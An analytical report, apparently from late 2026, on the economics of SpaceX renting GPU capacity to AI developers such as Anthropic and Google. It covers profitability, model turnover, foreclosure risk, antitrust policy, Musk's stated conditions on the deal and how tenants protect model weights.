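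Oracle's cash flow is a better guide to the economics of its GPUs than its profit, which includes a large and much older software business. Free cash flow was −$5.4 billion after $28.5 billion of capital expenditure, so Oracle generated about $23 billion of cash from operations in the quarter, more than its total revenue. That is hard to explain unless customers paid for much of their computing power in advance. This is consistent with 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a report on Oracle's September earnings call, where management said that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts needed no extra money from Oracle because customers would pay up front or bring their own hardware.

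Anthropic and OpenAI had models of almost equal quality in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about 15% of revenue, while OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. According to 金融界, OpenAI's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would take the loss to about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

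Part of the difference is due to who the customers are. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) says Anthropic has cornered the corporate market with its coding tools, while OpenAI focused more on consumers and began showing them advertisements in February to earn more from them. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half its revenue, so the gap may narrow. A leading model evidently isn't enough to make a profit, since the developer also needs customers who will pay well for it.

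Google's cloud division did best among the buyers of AI hardware, with revenue of $30.7 billion and an operating margin of 36.2%. Google has its own leading model, and its own chips let it avoid paying some of Nvidia's profit margin. But the division looks better in this comparison than it should, because it also sells ordinary storage and business software, and Alphabet keeps the cost of developing its general AI models outside the division's accounts. Alphabet as a whole spent more on equipment than it generated in cash, and Rijo reports that it raised $12.4 billion from selling shares and $28.7 billion from notes.

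Google Cloud earned about $11.1 billion from operations, SpaceX's AI division $0.4 billion and CoreWeave $0.2 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together lost about $11.5 billion. The five businesses therefore roughly broke even as a group, while Nvidia earned $77.5 billion in the same quarter. So far, the shortage of computing power has mostly enriched Nvidia, which sells the chips.

These results come from companies that are growing very fast, and they understate what both kinds of business could earn later. Companies that rent out computing power already bear staff, interest and some depreciation costs for data centres that are only partly in use. By the earlier estimates, a gigawatt fully rented at Anthropic's first price would have an operating margin of about 40% before interest, far above SpaceX's 6%. Developers, meanwhile, are paying for research on models they haven't sold yet. The accounts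 are good evidence that owning chips hasn't been an easy way to make money in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028.

### The case for computing power

The best argument for owning computing power is that competitors can't copy a data centre just by learning how SpaceX built it. They would still need chips, memory, electricity and a site, whereas if they learned how Anthropic trains its models, they could try the same thing.

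Oracle has the clearest evidence of how scarce GPUs are. According to 龙, its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that all the GPU contracts that expired in the quarter to August had been renewed or resold for 20% more than their original price. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old, and 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs were in use. Oracle has a reason to give investors good news about renewals, but its figures are precise and describe completed sales, so they are more useful than Musk's remark that SpaceX could rent out its compute several times over.

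SpaceX also doesn't have to predict which AI developer will win, because a GPU that runs Claude this month can run another developer's model the next. If OpenAI took half of Anthropic's customers, OpenAI would need more chips and Anthropic fewer, and SpaceX could rent OpenAI the chips that Anthropic no longer needed.

This works less well for very large owners, because few tenants can use a gigawatt of capacity. CBINEWS reports that nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion in signed contracts comes from one agreement with OpenAI, and that doubts about OpenAI have hurt Oracle's shares. Oracle's contracts with everyone else more than doubled in a year, so it is becoming less dependent on OpenAI. But SpaceX gets over a third of its revenue from Anthropic, and to replace it, SpaceX would have to find another developer with billions of dollars a month to spend.

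### How quickly a model loses its lead

Models lose first place much faster than chips lose their value. Newer models overtook Grok 4.5 within about a week of its release in July, and the two models that shared first place on Epoch AI's index in late October had lost it by 11 November.

Open-weight models put further pressure on the leaders. Their developers publish the parameters, so any company with enough GPUs can run them without paying the developer by the token. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

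A three-month lead leaves little time to recover the cost of training. If SpaceX gave up $1.5 billion of rent to train a new Grok, and customers paid extra for it only during those three months, the model would have to add about $500 million a month to SpaceX's income to break even, twice as much as with a six-month lead.

Economists have found similar turnover in what customers use. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many developers' models. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks, and many applications used several models at once. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Mert Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that there were frequent changes among the leading models and that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. OpenRouter attracts people who like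 to switch, so its data probably exaggerate how easily a large company would leave its supplier.

CBINEWS reports that cheaper open-weight models are putting pressure on what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. 金融界 reports that OpenAI cut the price of its newest model to attract business customers.

But a developer can stay ahead after one of its models is overtaken. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the October index, and they had held most of the top places in July with older models. A customer who stays with Anthropic gets the next Claude when it comes out. Anthropic's revenue was up 1,127% on the previous year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), though no single Claude model stayed ahead for long in that time. Anthropic can keep producing leading models, and it has customers who have built their work around them. xAI reached first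 place once, in July 2025, but couldn't keep producing leading models.

### The case for models

Customers pay far more for a model they prefer than for one with similar scores. In August, Grok 4.6 scored almost the same as Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost less than half as much. Anthropic was still so short of chips that it kept renting more from SpaceX. If buyers treated all good models alike, many would have moved to Grok. Some of this loyalty may reflect Anthropic's coding tools or reputation, and results on the harder October index suggest the two models differed more than their August scores showed.

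Nvidia's next products will also make today's chips less valuable, even if they still work. Oracle's renewals show that four-year-old GPUs can earn more than they did when new, but that is because better ones are in short supply.

Suppliers are working to end the shortage of computing power. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments, the orders it has placed for parts and manufacturing, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia wouldn't order that much more unless it expected to ship many more chips. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure will rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Each data centre that eases the shortage lowers what SpaceX can charge.

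The largest customers are also preparing to rely less on the companies that rent them computing power. Google wants SpaceX's chips only until its own data centres are ready, and Anthropic plans to lease chips itself, which would leave its partners supplying only the site and power. Some Oracle customers likewise bring their own hardware. A company can still profit from supplying space and electricity, but it would earn a property developer's margin instead of $5 or $11 per GPU-hour.

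### Who profits from an invention?

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece asked why inventors often earn less than the companies that imitate or supply them. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. EMI entered the American market in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business about two years later. Its competitors could copy the technology, and companies such as General Electric already had the sales and service staff that hospitals needed.

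Teece's answer depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the "complementary assets", the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution or technical support. When copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns a complementary asset that is hard to get. Teece distinguished specialised assets, which suit a particular invention, from generic ones, which suit many. But an inventor can hire a generic asset from any of several suppliers, so owning one normally gives a company little bargaining power.

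GPUs are close to generic, so SpaceX can rent them to another customer and Anthropic can rent from another supplier. While chips are scarce, only SpaceX benefits from this, because customers outnumber available machines. Once there are enough chips, Anthropic benefits more. On Teece's account, then, SpaceX's strong position comes from the shortage, and owning GPUs alone would not sustain it.

Nvidia's position is more durable than that of a landlord renting out its chips, because programmers write so much AI software specifically for Nvidia's hardware. But Nvidia depends on the shortage too. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. That may reflect higher memory prices or the cost of introducing its new Rubin chips. If memory is the reason, some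 of Nvidia's profit is moving to its suppliers.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion for developers in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models. Training costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the developer with the most sales has the lowest training cost per sale. The same model can also serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but expected these economies of scale and scope to push the market towards fewer companies. A developer that survived could charge more, and the companies renting it computing power would have fewer alternative customers.

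The evidence so far fits both accounts. Competition is still fierce, as Korinek and Vipra found, and Anthropic's growth suggests sales are already concentrating among a few developers. But the open-weight models show that copying is still fairly easy, which by Teece's argument favours whoever owns the scarce computing power.

### With and without a shortage

Combining these arguments with the three-number model gives four cases. The table assumes that the best developer earns $7.00 per GPU-hour unless competition forces its prices down, and that the next-best earns $5.00 where one developer is clearly ahead. Developers still have to pay for research out of what they keep.

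| | Too few chips | Enough chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer clearly ahead | Rent of at least $5.00, so the leader keeps up to $2.00 | Rent of about $3.61, so the leader keeps about $3.39 |
| Several equally good models | Rent close to $7.00, so developers keep almost nothing | Rent and developers' income both near $3.61, so customers benefit |

In the first column, developers bid against each other for chips. The leader has to offer slightly more than its nearest competitor could afford, and if several developers are equally good, they end up paying nearly everything they earn for chips. Cheap open-weight models don't necessarily hurt the chips' owner, because someone still needs chips to run them. As long as there are too few chips to serve everyone who would pay, the price of tokens stays high, and the chips' owner collects most of it.

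When there are enough chips, the companies renting out computing power compete for customers, and the rent falls towards the cost of a new data centre. It could fall lower for a time if they build too many data centres. A developer with a clear lead then keeps the savings. If no developer has a clear lead, they also have to cut their prices, and most of the benefit goes to the people and businesses using AI.

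The strong claim is right about one risk, since during a shortage SpaceX can do well whether Anthropic, OpenAI or an open-weight model comes out ahead. But SpaceX is still exposed to a fall in prices across the industry and to a larger supply of chips. The claim holds only in the first column of the table, while a developer with a clear lead does well in either column. Late 2026 looks most like the first column, with a few developers close together at the top, and those are about the best conditions for a company that rents out computing power.

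By the same arithmetic, SpaceX has a reason to keep improving Grok. With a model as good as Claude and as many willing customers, it could earn $7.00 per GPU-hour on its own chips instead of $5.27 in rent. The extra $1.73 comes to about $15,000 a year per GPU. The AI division spent $2.18 billion on research and development in the second quarter, or $8.7 billion a year at that rate, so the extra income would cover that spending if the model ran on about 575,000 GPUs. If the rent were $3.61, about 295,000 GPUs would be enough, provided customers still paid as much for the model.

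SpaceX already has that many GPUs. But it also already spends that much on research, and Grok still trails, so a leading model would probably cost more. If SpaceX managed to build one, its rental business would lose value as the model gained it, because each hour on SpaceX's chips would be worth less to a tenant.

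## How do rentals between rivals change competition and control in frontier AI?

SpaceX's rentals haven't yet reduced the number of companies building leading models, and they have helped one of those companies, Anthropic, grow. But the rentals also give Musk leverage over a competitor he publicly insulted in February.

### How many frontier developers are left?

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models within ten points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's October index. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, also counted three frontier labs in May, so the top group was no smaller in October than when the rentals began. A looser count adds three companies that train their own large models and are trying to catch up.

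| Developer | Position in late 2026 | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | First on the October index | Rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |
| OpenAI | One point behind Anthropic | Rented from Oracle, Microsoft and others |
| Google | Eight points behind Anthropic | Mostly its own, with some GPUs rented from SpaceX |
| Moonshot AI | Twelve points behind Anthropic | Unclear |
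| SpaceX | 27 points behind with Grok 4.6, probably closer with Grok 4.7 | Its own |
| Meta | Back among the stronger developers since August | Mostly its own |

Meta's return to competition is evidence that frontier AI is not steadily concentrating in fewer companies. Meta fell behind after the disappointing launch of its Llama 4 model in 2025. It then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of catching up. In August 2026 it released models that Axios described as competitive at a much lower cost, including one small enough to run on a laptop. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders.

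Axios also reported that Google had lost many of its best AI researchers, including its chief scientist, so third place may not be secure either. But Meta and SpaceX could both pay for their comebacks with money from other businesses, such as advertising and satellites, so their example does little to show that a startup without that income could recover too.

SpaceX still competes in frontier AI. It closed or shrank several side projects in the autumn, but it plans to release Grok 5. In August Musk told employees that SpaceX "must succeed on the software front", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. The technology site Tom's Hardware interpreted the first Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from an older machine while SpaceX trained Grok on Colossus II.

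The rental business has grown well beyond that older machine. The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks over the summer about renting capacity to Microsoft. If SpaceX eventually gives up on Grok, one fewer developer will be trying to reach the frontier, but Grok was already behind before SpaceX had its first tenant.

### Could SpaceX starve its competitors of chips?

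Economists call it input foreclosure when a company that supplies something its competitors need uses that position against them, for example by refusing to sell, charging too much or providing a worse service. Competition authorities usually ask whether the supplier is able to do this, whether it would gain by it, and whether customers would suffer.

IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Regulators feared that Nvidia would cut those competitors off.

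SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by withdrawing computing power. It will supply roughly a third of Anthropic's capacity over the coming year. From early 2027 it can give 90 days' notice to end the rental, but a large data centre usually takes at least a year to build. Andrew Moore, who once ran Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Those plans will work only if another supplier has spare machines.

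SpaceX has much less power over other developers. Google rents too little to depend on it, and OpenAI gets its chips elsewhere.

Cutting Anthropic off would also be expensive for SpaceX, which would give up $3.1 billion a month. Suppose SpaceX kept the chips for Grok, Anthropic lost a third of its revenue along with a third of its capacity, and some of the customers it could no longer serve moved to Grok. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that lost revenue would be about $1.9 billion a month, so even if all of it went to Grok, SpaceX would gain less than it gave up.

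| Share of the lost sales that goes to Grok | Grok's extra revenue per month | Rent given up per month | Net effect on SpaceX's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| Half | $0.9 billion | $3.1 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| A tenth | $0.2 billion | $3.1 billion | −$2.9 billion |

SpaceX would lose money even in the first row, which assumes that nobody who leaves Claude chooses ChatGPT or Gemini. Anthropic's sales may be much higher by the time SpaceX can give notice. But if half of the lost sales went to Grok, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach about $19 billion a month, more than three times its third-quarter pace, for SpaceX to break even.

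SpaceX could avoid most of the loss by renting the chips to another company. In late November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Musk had said Google wants more of them. Such a rental would hurt Anthropic but do little for Grok, because the chips would help a different competitor.

SpaceX's motive is harder to judge when it charges a rival more than when it refuses to rent, because shortages also raise rents. One test is whether SpaceX charges its closest competitors more than other tenants for the same chips. The known contracts show no sign of this. Google pays more per GPU than Anthropic did at first, but it probably gets newer hardware, and both companies compete with Grok.

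The calculation assumes that Musk cares mainly about money, and he may not. It also covers only the cost of removing an existing tenant. Turning away a new one costs almost nothing when others are waiting to pay the same rent, so SpaceX could refuse to rent to OpenAI and lose little. Alberto argues that Musk would rather help Anthropic than see OpenAI's Sam Altman win, though business reasons explain the Anthropic deal well enough. There is no evidence that OpenAI has asked SpaceX for chips.

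### Does a landlord compete less hard?

Renting to a competitor could also make SpaceX less eager to beat it. In the third quarter, Anthropic apparently paid SpaceX about 30 cents of every dollar it earned. If Grok takes a dollar of business from Claude and Anthropic then rents fewer chips, SpaceX could lose up to 30 cents in rent. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can rent them to another customer and lose nothing. The effect would be noticeable only when chips are plentiful, which is also when SpaceX would most want to keep Anthropic as a customer.

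So far, Musk's behaviour suggests the opposite. He demanded that the Grok engineers generate more revenue while SpaceX was collecting rent, and the company spent $60 billion in shares on Cursor.

### Competing without a data centre

Rentals can also increase competition, because a developer that rents computing power doesn't have to build its own data centres. Anthropic has one of the best models in the world and owns very little hardware. If no one rented out computing power, only companies rich enough to build gigawatts of data centres could have trained a model like Claude, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would have faced one fewer serious competitor.

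SpaceX has also given developers another large supplier of computing power. Roytburg reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn margins of more than 30% on the computing power they sell to AI developers. A fourth supplier of that size should eventually push those margins down, although SpaceX's prices have been high so far.

Small developers benefit less. SpaceX's two largest known tenants were already among the three leaders when they signed, and each pays around a billion dollars a month or more. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, found a similar problem when they studied earlier AI partnerships. In a 2023 document, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity" but couldn't commit to long contracts. A cloud company also complained that a few large customers were using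 a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, at steep discounts, and that this was encouraging hoarding.

The same thing could happen at SpaceX, because a new company can't rent chips that Anthropic has reserved for three years, even if it needs them for only three weeks. Rentals have therefore made it easier for a few well-funded developers to stay at the frontier, but there is little sign that they have helped new companies reach it.

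### What the competition authorities have done

The FTC staff's study, published in January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Each of the three companies rented out computing power, developed its own AI, and had invested in the developer it supplied. The staff warned that such companies might limit other developers' access to chips, and that developers might find it hard to switch suppliers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the press release that the partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

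SpaceX's rentals differ from these partnerships because SpaceX isn't known to own a stake in Anthropic. It therefore has less reason than Amazon or Google to favour Anthropic over other tenants, but it would also lose less if Anthropic failed.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the study but objected to its warnings. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called them speculation based on a quick study of three deals, and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He later became the FTC's chairman. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

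Another law firm's survey, Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), describes a permissive climate for technology deals in the United States. Antitrust agencies conducted few long reviews of large AI deals that secured inputs or infrastructure, and took no enforcement action against them. The agencies paid more attention to companies that hire a startup's staff and license its technology instead of buying the startup. In February 2026 they also asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, to replace guidelines from 2000. That guidance might eventually cover deals like SpaceX's, but the survey lists no case about such deals.

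Part of the reason may be that American merger rules require companies to report purchases of other companies or their assets above a certain size. An ordinary contract for computing power generally isn't such a purchase, so SpaceX and Anthropic probably had nothing to report.

ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor did need regulatory clearance. The companies signed the agreement on 16 June. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reports that they had completed the regulatory procedures by 13 August, and Verdict reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August. A full investigation usually takes many months, so the authorities probably had no serious objections.

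IPWatchdog had predicted this in May. Cursor and SpaceX had overlapping coding products, but both trailed the leaders, and programmers could get coding agents from many other companies. Owning Cursor also wouldn't stop SpaceX from wanting to rent chips to other developers. IPWatchdog therefore expected the purchase to increase competition by giving OpenAI and Anthropic a stronger opponent.

That is a reasonable view of the purchase alone, but SpaceX now owns both a popular coding tool that offers other companies' models and the computers some of those models run on. Before the purchase, Cursor let programmers choose models from several leading labs. SpaceX could make Grok the default or place Claude where fewer people would see it. But Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude to Cursor and Grok Bot, so each company has a way to retaliate.

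European authorities have intervened more readily. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let competing AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for free while it investigates Meta's decision to exclude them. According to Goodwin, the Commission reasoned that competition in a fast-moving market can be lost long before a final decision. The Commission has also made AI and cloud computing priorities under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large technology platforms. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft promised in March to make it cheaper and easier for customers to switch between cloud providers.

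In the WhatsApp case, Meta resembles a landlord shutting out a competing tenant, but the case rests on a provisional finding that Meta dominates messaging in Europe. SpaceX doesn't dominate computing power, which customers can also rent from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A claim against SpaceX under American law would face the same difficulty. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, argues that courts could punish a supplier of scarce GPUs for refusing to deal with some customers. It relies on *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a company that ended a long-standing arrangement with a smaller competitor, but the rule from that case applies to monopolists, and so would not cover SpaceX.

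Anthropic's protection against SpaceX therefore comes mainly from its contract. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, based on an interview with two lawyers at the firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the next big disputes in AI may be about access to compute, data and distribution more than the models themselves. If so, the terms SpaceX chose not to file will become more important.

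### Musk's opinion of his tenant

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" on X and wrote that it hated Western civilisation. Three months later he rented Colossus 1 to the company. According to Alberto, he explained that he had spent the previous week with senior people from Anthropic and that "no one set off my evil detector". He added that Claude would "probably be good" as long as the company kept examining itself critically.

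Musk told another X user that SpaceX could take its chips back if Claude did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg notes that the official announcement didn't mention this condition and that it may not be in the contract. Alberto calls the arrangement a "golden leash" because Musk would decide what counts as harm.

Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can cancel the rentals for any reason with 90 days' notice. A right to reclaim the chips over harm would therefore matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner or without notice. The contract that would show this has not been published.

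In July, Musk promised not to cut Anthropic off in a way that would seriously hurt it. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) lists the precedents he cited. Tesla promised in 2014 not to sue people who used its patents in good faith, and it later opened its charging network to other carmakers. SpaceX launches satellites for competing networks, and Musk says it does so without overcharging them or imposing unfair terms.

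SpaceX's satellite launches are the most relevant precedent, because they are a scarce service that it sells to companies that compete with Starlink. They suggest that SpaceX can treat a competitor as an ordinary customer for years. But SpaceX has more to gain by hurting Anthropic than it ever had by delaying a satellite, because Grok is well behind Claude, while Starlink was well ahead of the companies whose satellites SpaceX launched. Begeek also points out that Musk sued OpenAI, which suggests that he isn't relaxed about competitors.

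Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg in May that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years. His doubts were mostly about Musk, who he said "can change his mind." Musk went from calling Anthropic "evil" to calling it "the leader in AI" within five months, and he has enough votes at SpaceX that other shareholders couldn't overrule him if he changed his mind again. The rent SpaceX collects is a better reason to expect the deal to last than Musk's promise.

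### What the owner of the machines can see

SpaceX controls the electricity, cooling and network connections at its data centres, and its technicians have physical access to the machines. It could therefore switch off Anthropic's capacity within minutes, whatever notice the contract requires. Anthropic would have legal claims afterwards, but its customers would notice the missing capacity at once.

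SpaceX can also learn a lot without reading any of Anthropic's files. It knows how many chips Anthropic orders and when. Power use and network traffic can reveal what the chips are doing, because a training run keeps thousands of them equally busy day and night, while inference rises and falls with users' working hours. So SpaceX could probably tell when Anthropic was training a large model on its machines and for how long.

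The cloud companies in the FTC study learned much more. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the industry's future hardware needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Those companies negotiated this access along with their investments, and a landlord like SpaceX would normally be entitled to less.

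The most valuable thing to steal would be the model's parameters, or weights. At one byte each, 1.5 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. A competitor with a copy could run the model without paying to train it.

SpaceX's contracts leave all rights in the models and data with Anthropic, so copying them would be illegal, but a legal right doesn't physically prevent it. Encryption protects the files on disks and on the network. It is harder to protect them while the model is running, because a chip can't do arithmetic on scrambled numbers. Nvidia's answer, available since the Hopper generation, is called confidential computing, and it works roughly like this:

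1. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip's owner can't read.
2. Before loading a model, the customer asks the chip for a signed statement of the software it is running.
3. If the statement matches what the customer approved, the customer sends the key that unscrambles the weights.
4. The chip unscrambles them in a protected area that the operator's software can't read.

This protects well against a curious administrator. It is weaker against someone with laboratory equipment and unlimited time alone with the machine, and it can't stop the owner from turning off the power. The contracts are private, so we don't know which protections Anthropic uses at Colossus.

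A competitor can also learn from Claude more easily through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Begeek reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this. It also reports that Musk, when asked about xAI at the OpenAI trial, said AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anyone with enough Claude accounts can try distillation, so hosting Claude gives SpaceX little advantage unless SpaceX can also read other customers' questions and answers.

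Stealing from a tenant would be against SpaceX's interests in any case. If Anthropic proved a theft, Google and every potential customer would have reason to stay away, and SpaceX could lose most of its rental income. That risk deters the company, but it is less likely to deter a single employee who wants to sell a copy.

### Faster leaders

Moving chips from Grok to Claude speeds up the companies that are already ahead. In 2025 more than half of the computing power at Colossus reportedly went unused. Anthropic now uses it to serve customers, which frees its other chips for training, and the extra sales help pay for research. A developer in the FTC study wrote that progress at the frontier is "primarily about money and compute", though it also depends on talent.

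If SpaceX supplies a third of Anthropic's computing capacity, Anthropic has about 50% more than it would have without SpaceX. If its capacity would otherwise double every year, Anthropic reaches this level about seven months sooner. Its models won't necessarily arrive seven months sooner, because research also takes ideas and people.

The effect on AI as a whole is smaller, because in a shortage Google, Microsoft or another developer would probably have rented many of the same chips if Anthropic hadn't. The clearest gain comes from chips that would otherwise have sat idle or been used less productively for Grok.

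Anthropic welcomed the first deal, saying it would "substantially" increase its computing resources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Ferguson, writing before the rentals began, offers a broader reason to welcome the deal. He thought AI could drive economic growth and might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies. Anthropic is one of the few developers that could mount such a challenge, although it depends on those companies for most of its chips.

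Moore was more uneasy. "The stakes are enormous," he told Roytburg, adding that companies were trying to get through the next six months and would "do whatever it takes". People who think AI is already advancing too fast to be made safe object more directly that the rentals put idle chips to work for the developers closest to building dangerous systems. One possible reply is that a careful developer should lead, and Musk's remark that Claude would probably be good fits that view. But SpaceX also rents to Google and has discussed renting to Microsoft, so it doesn't seem to choose its tenants for their caution.

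Musk shares some of the worry. He reportedly told Cursor's staff that he expected AI to become too advanced for people to control, but he is renting a large part of his computing power to the company he considers the leader. His threat to reclaim the chips is the only safeguard he has announced. It is weak because he hasn't defined the harm that would trigger it, no independent body would judge the case, and SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month while the chips stood idle.
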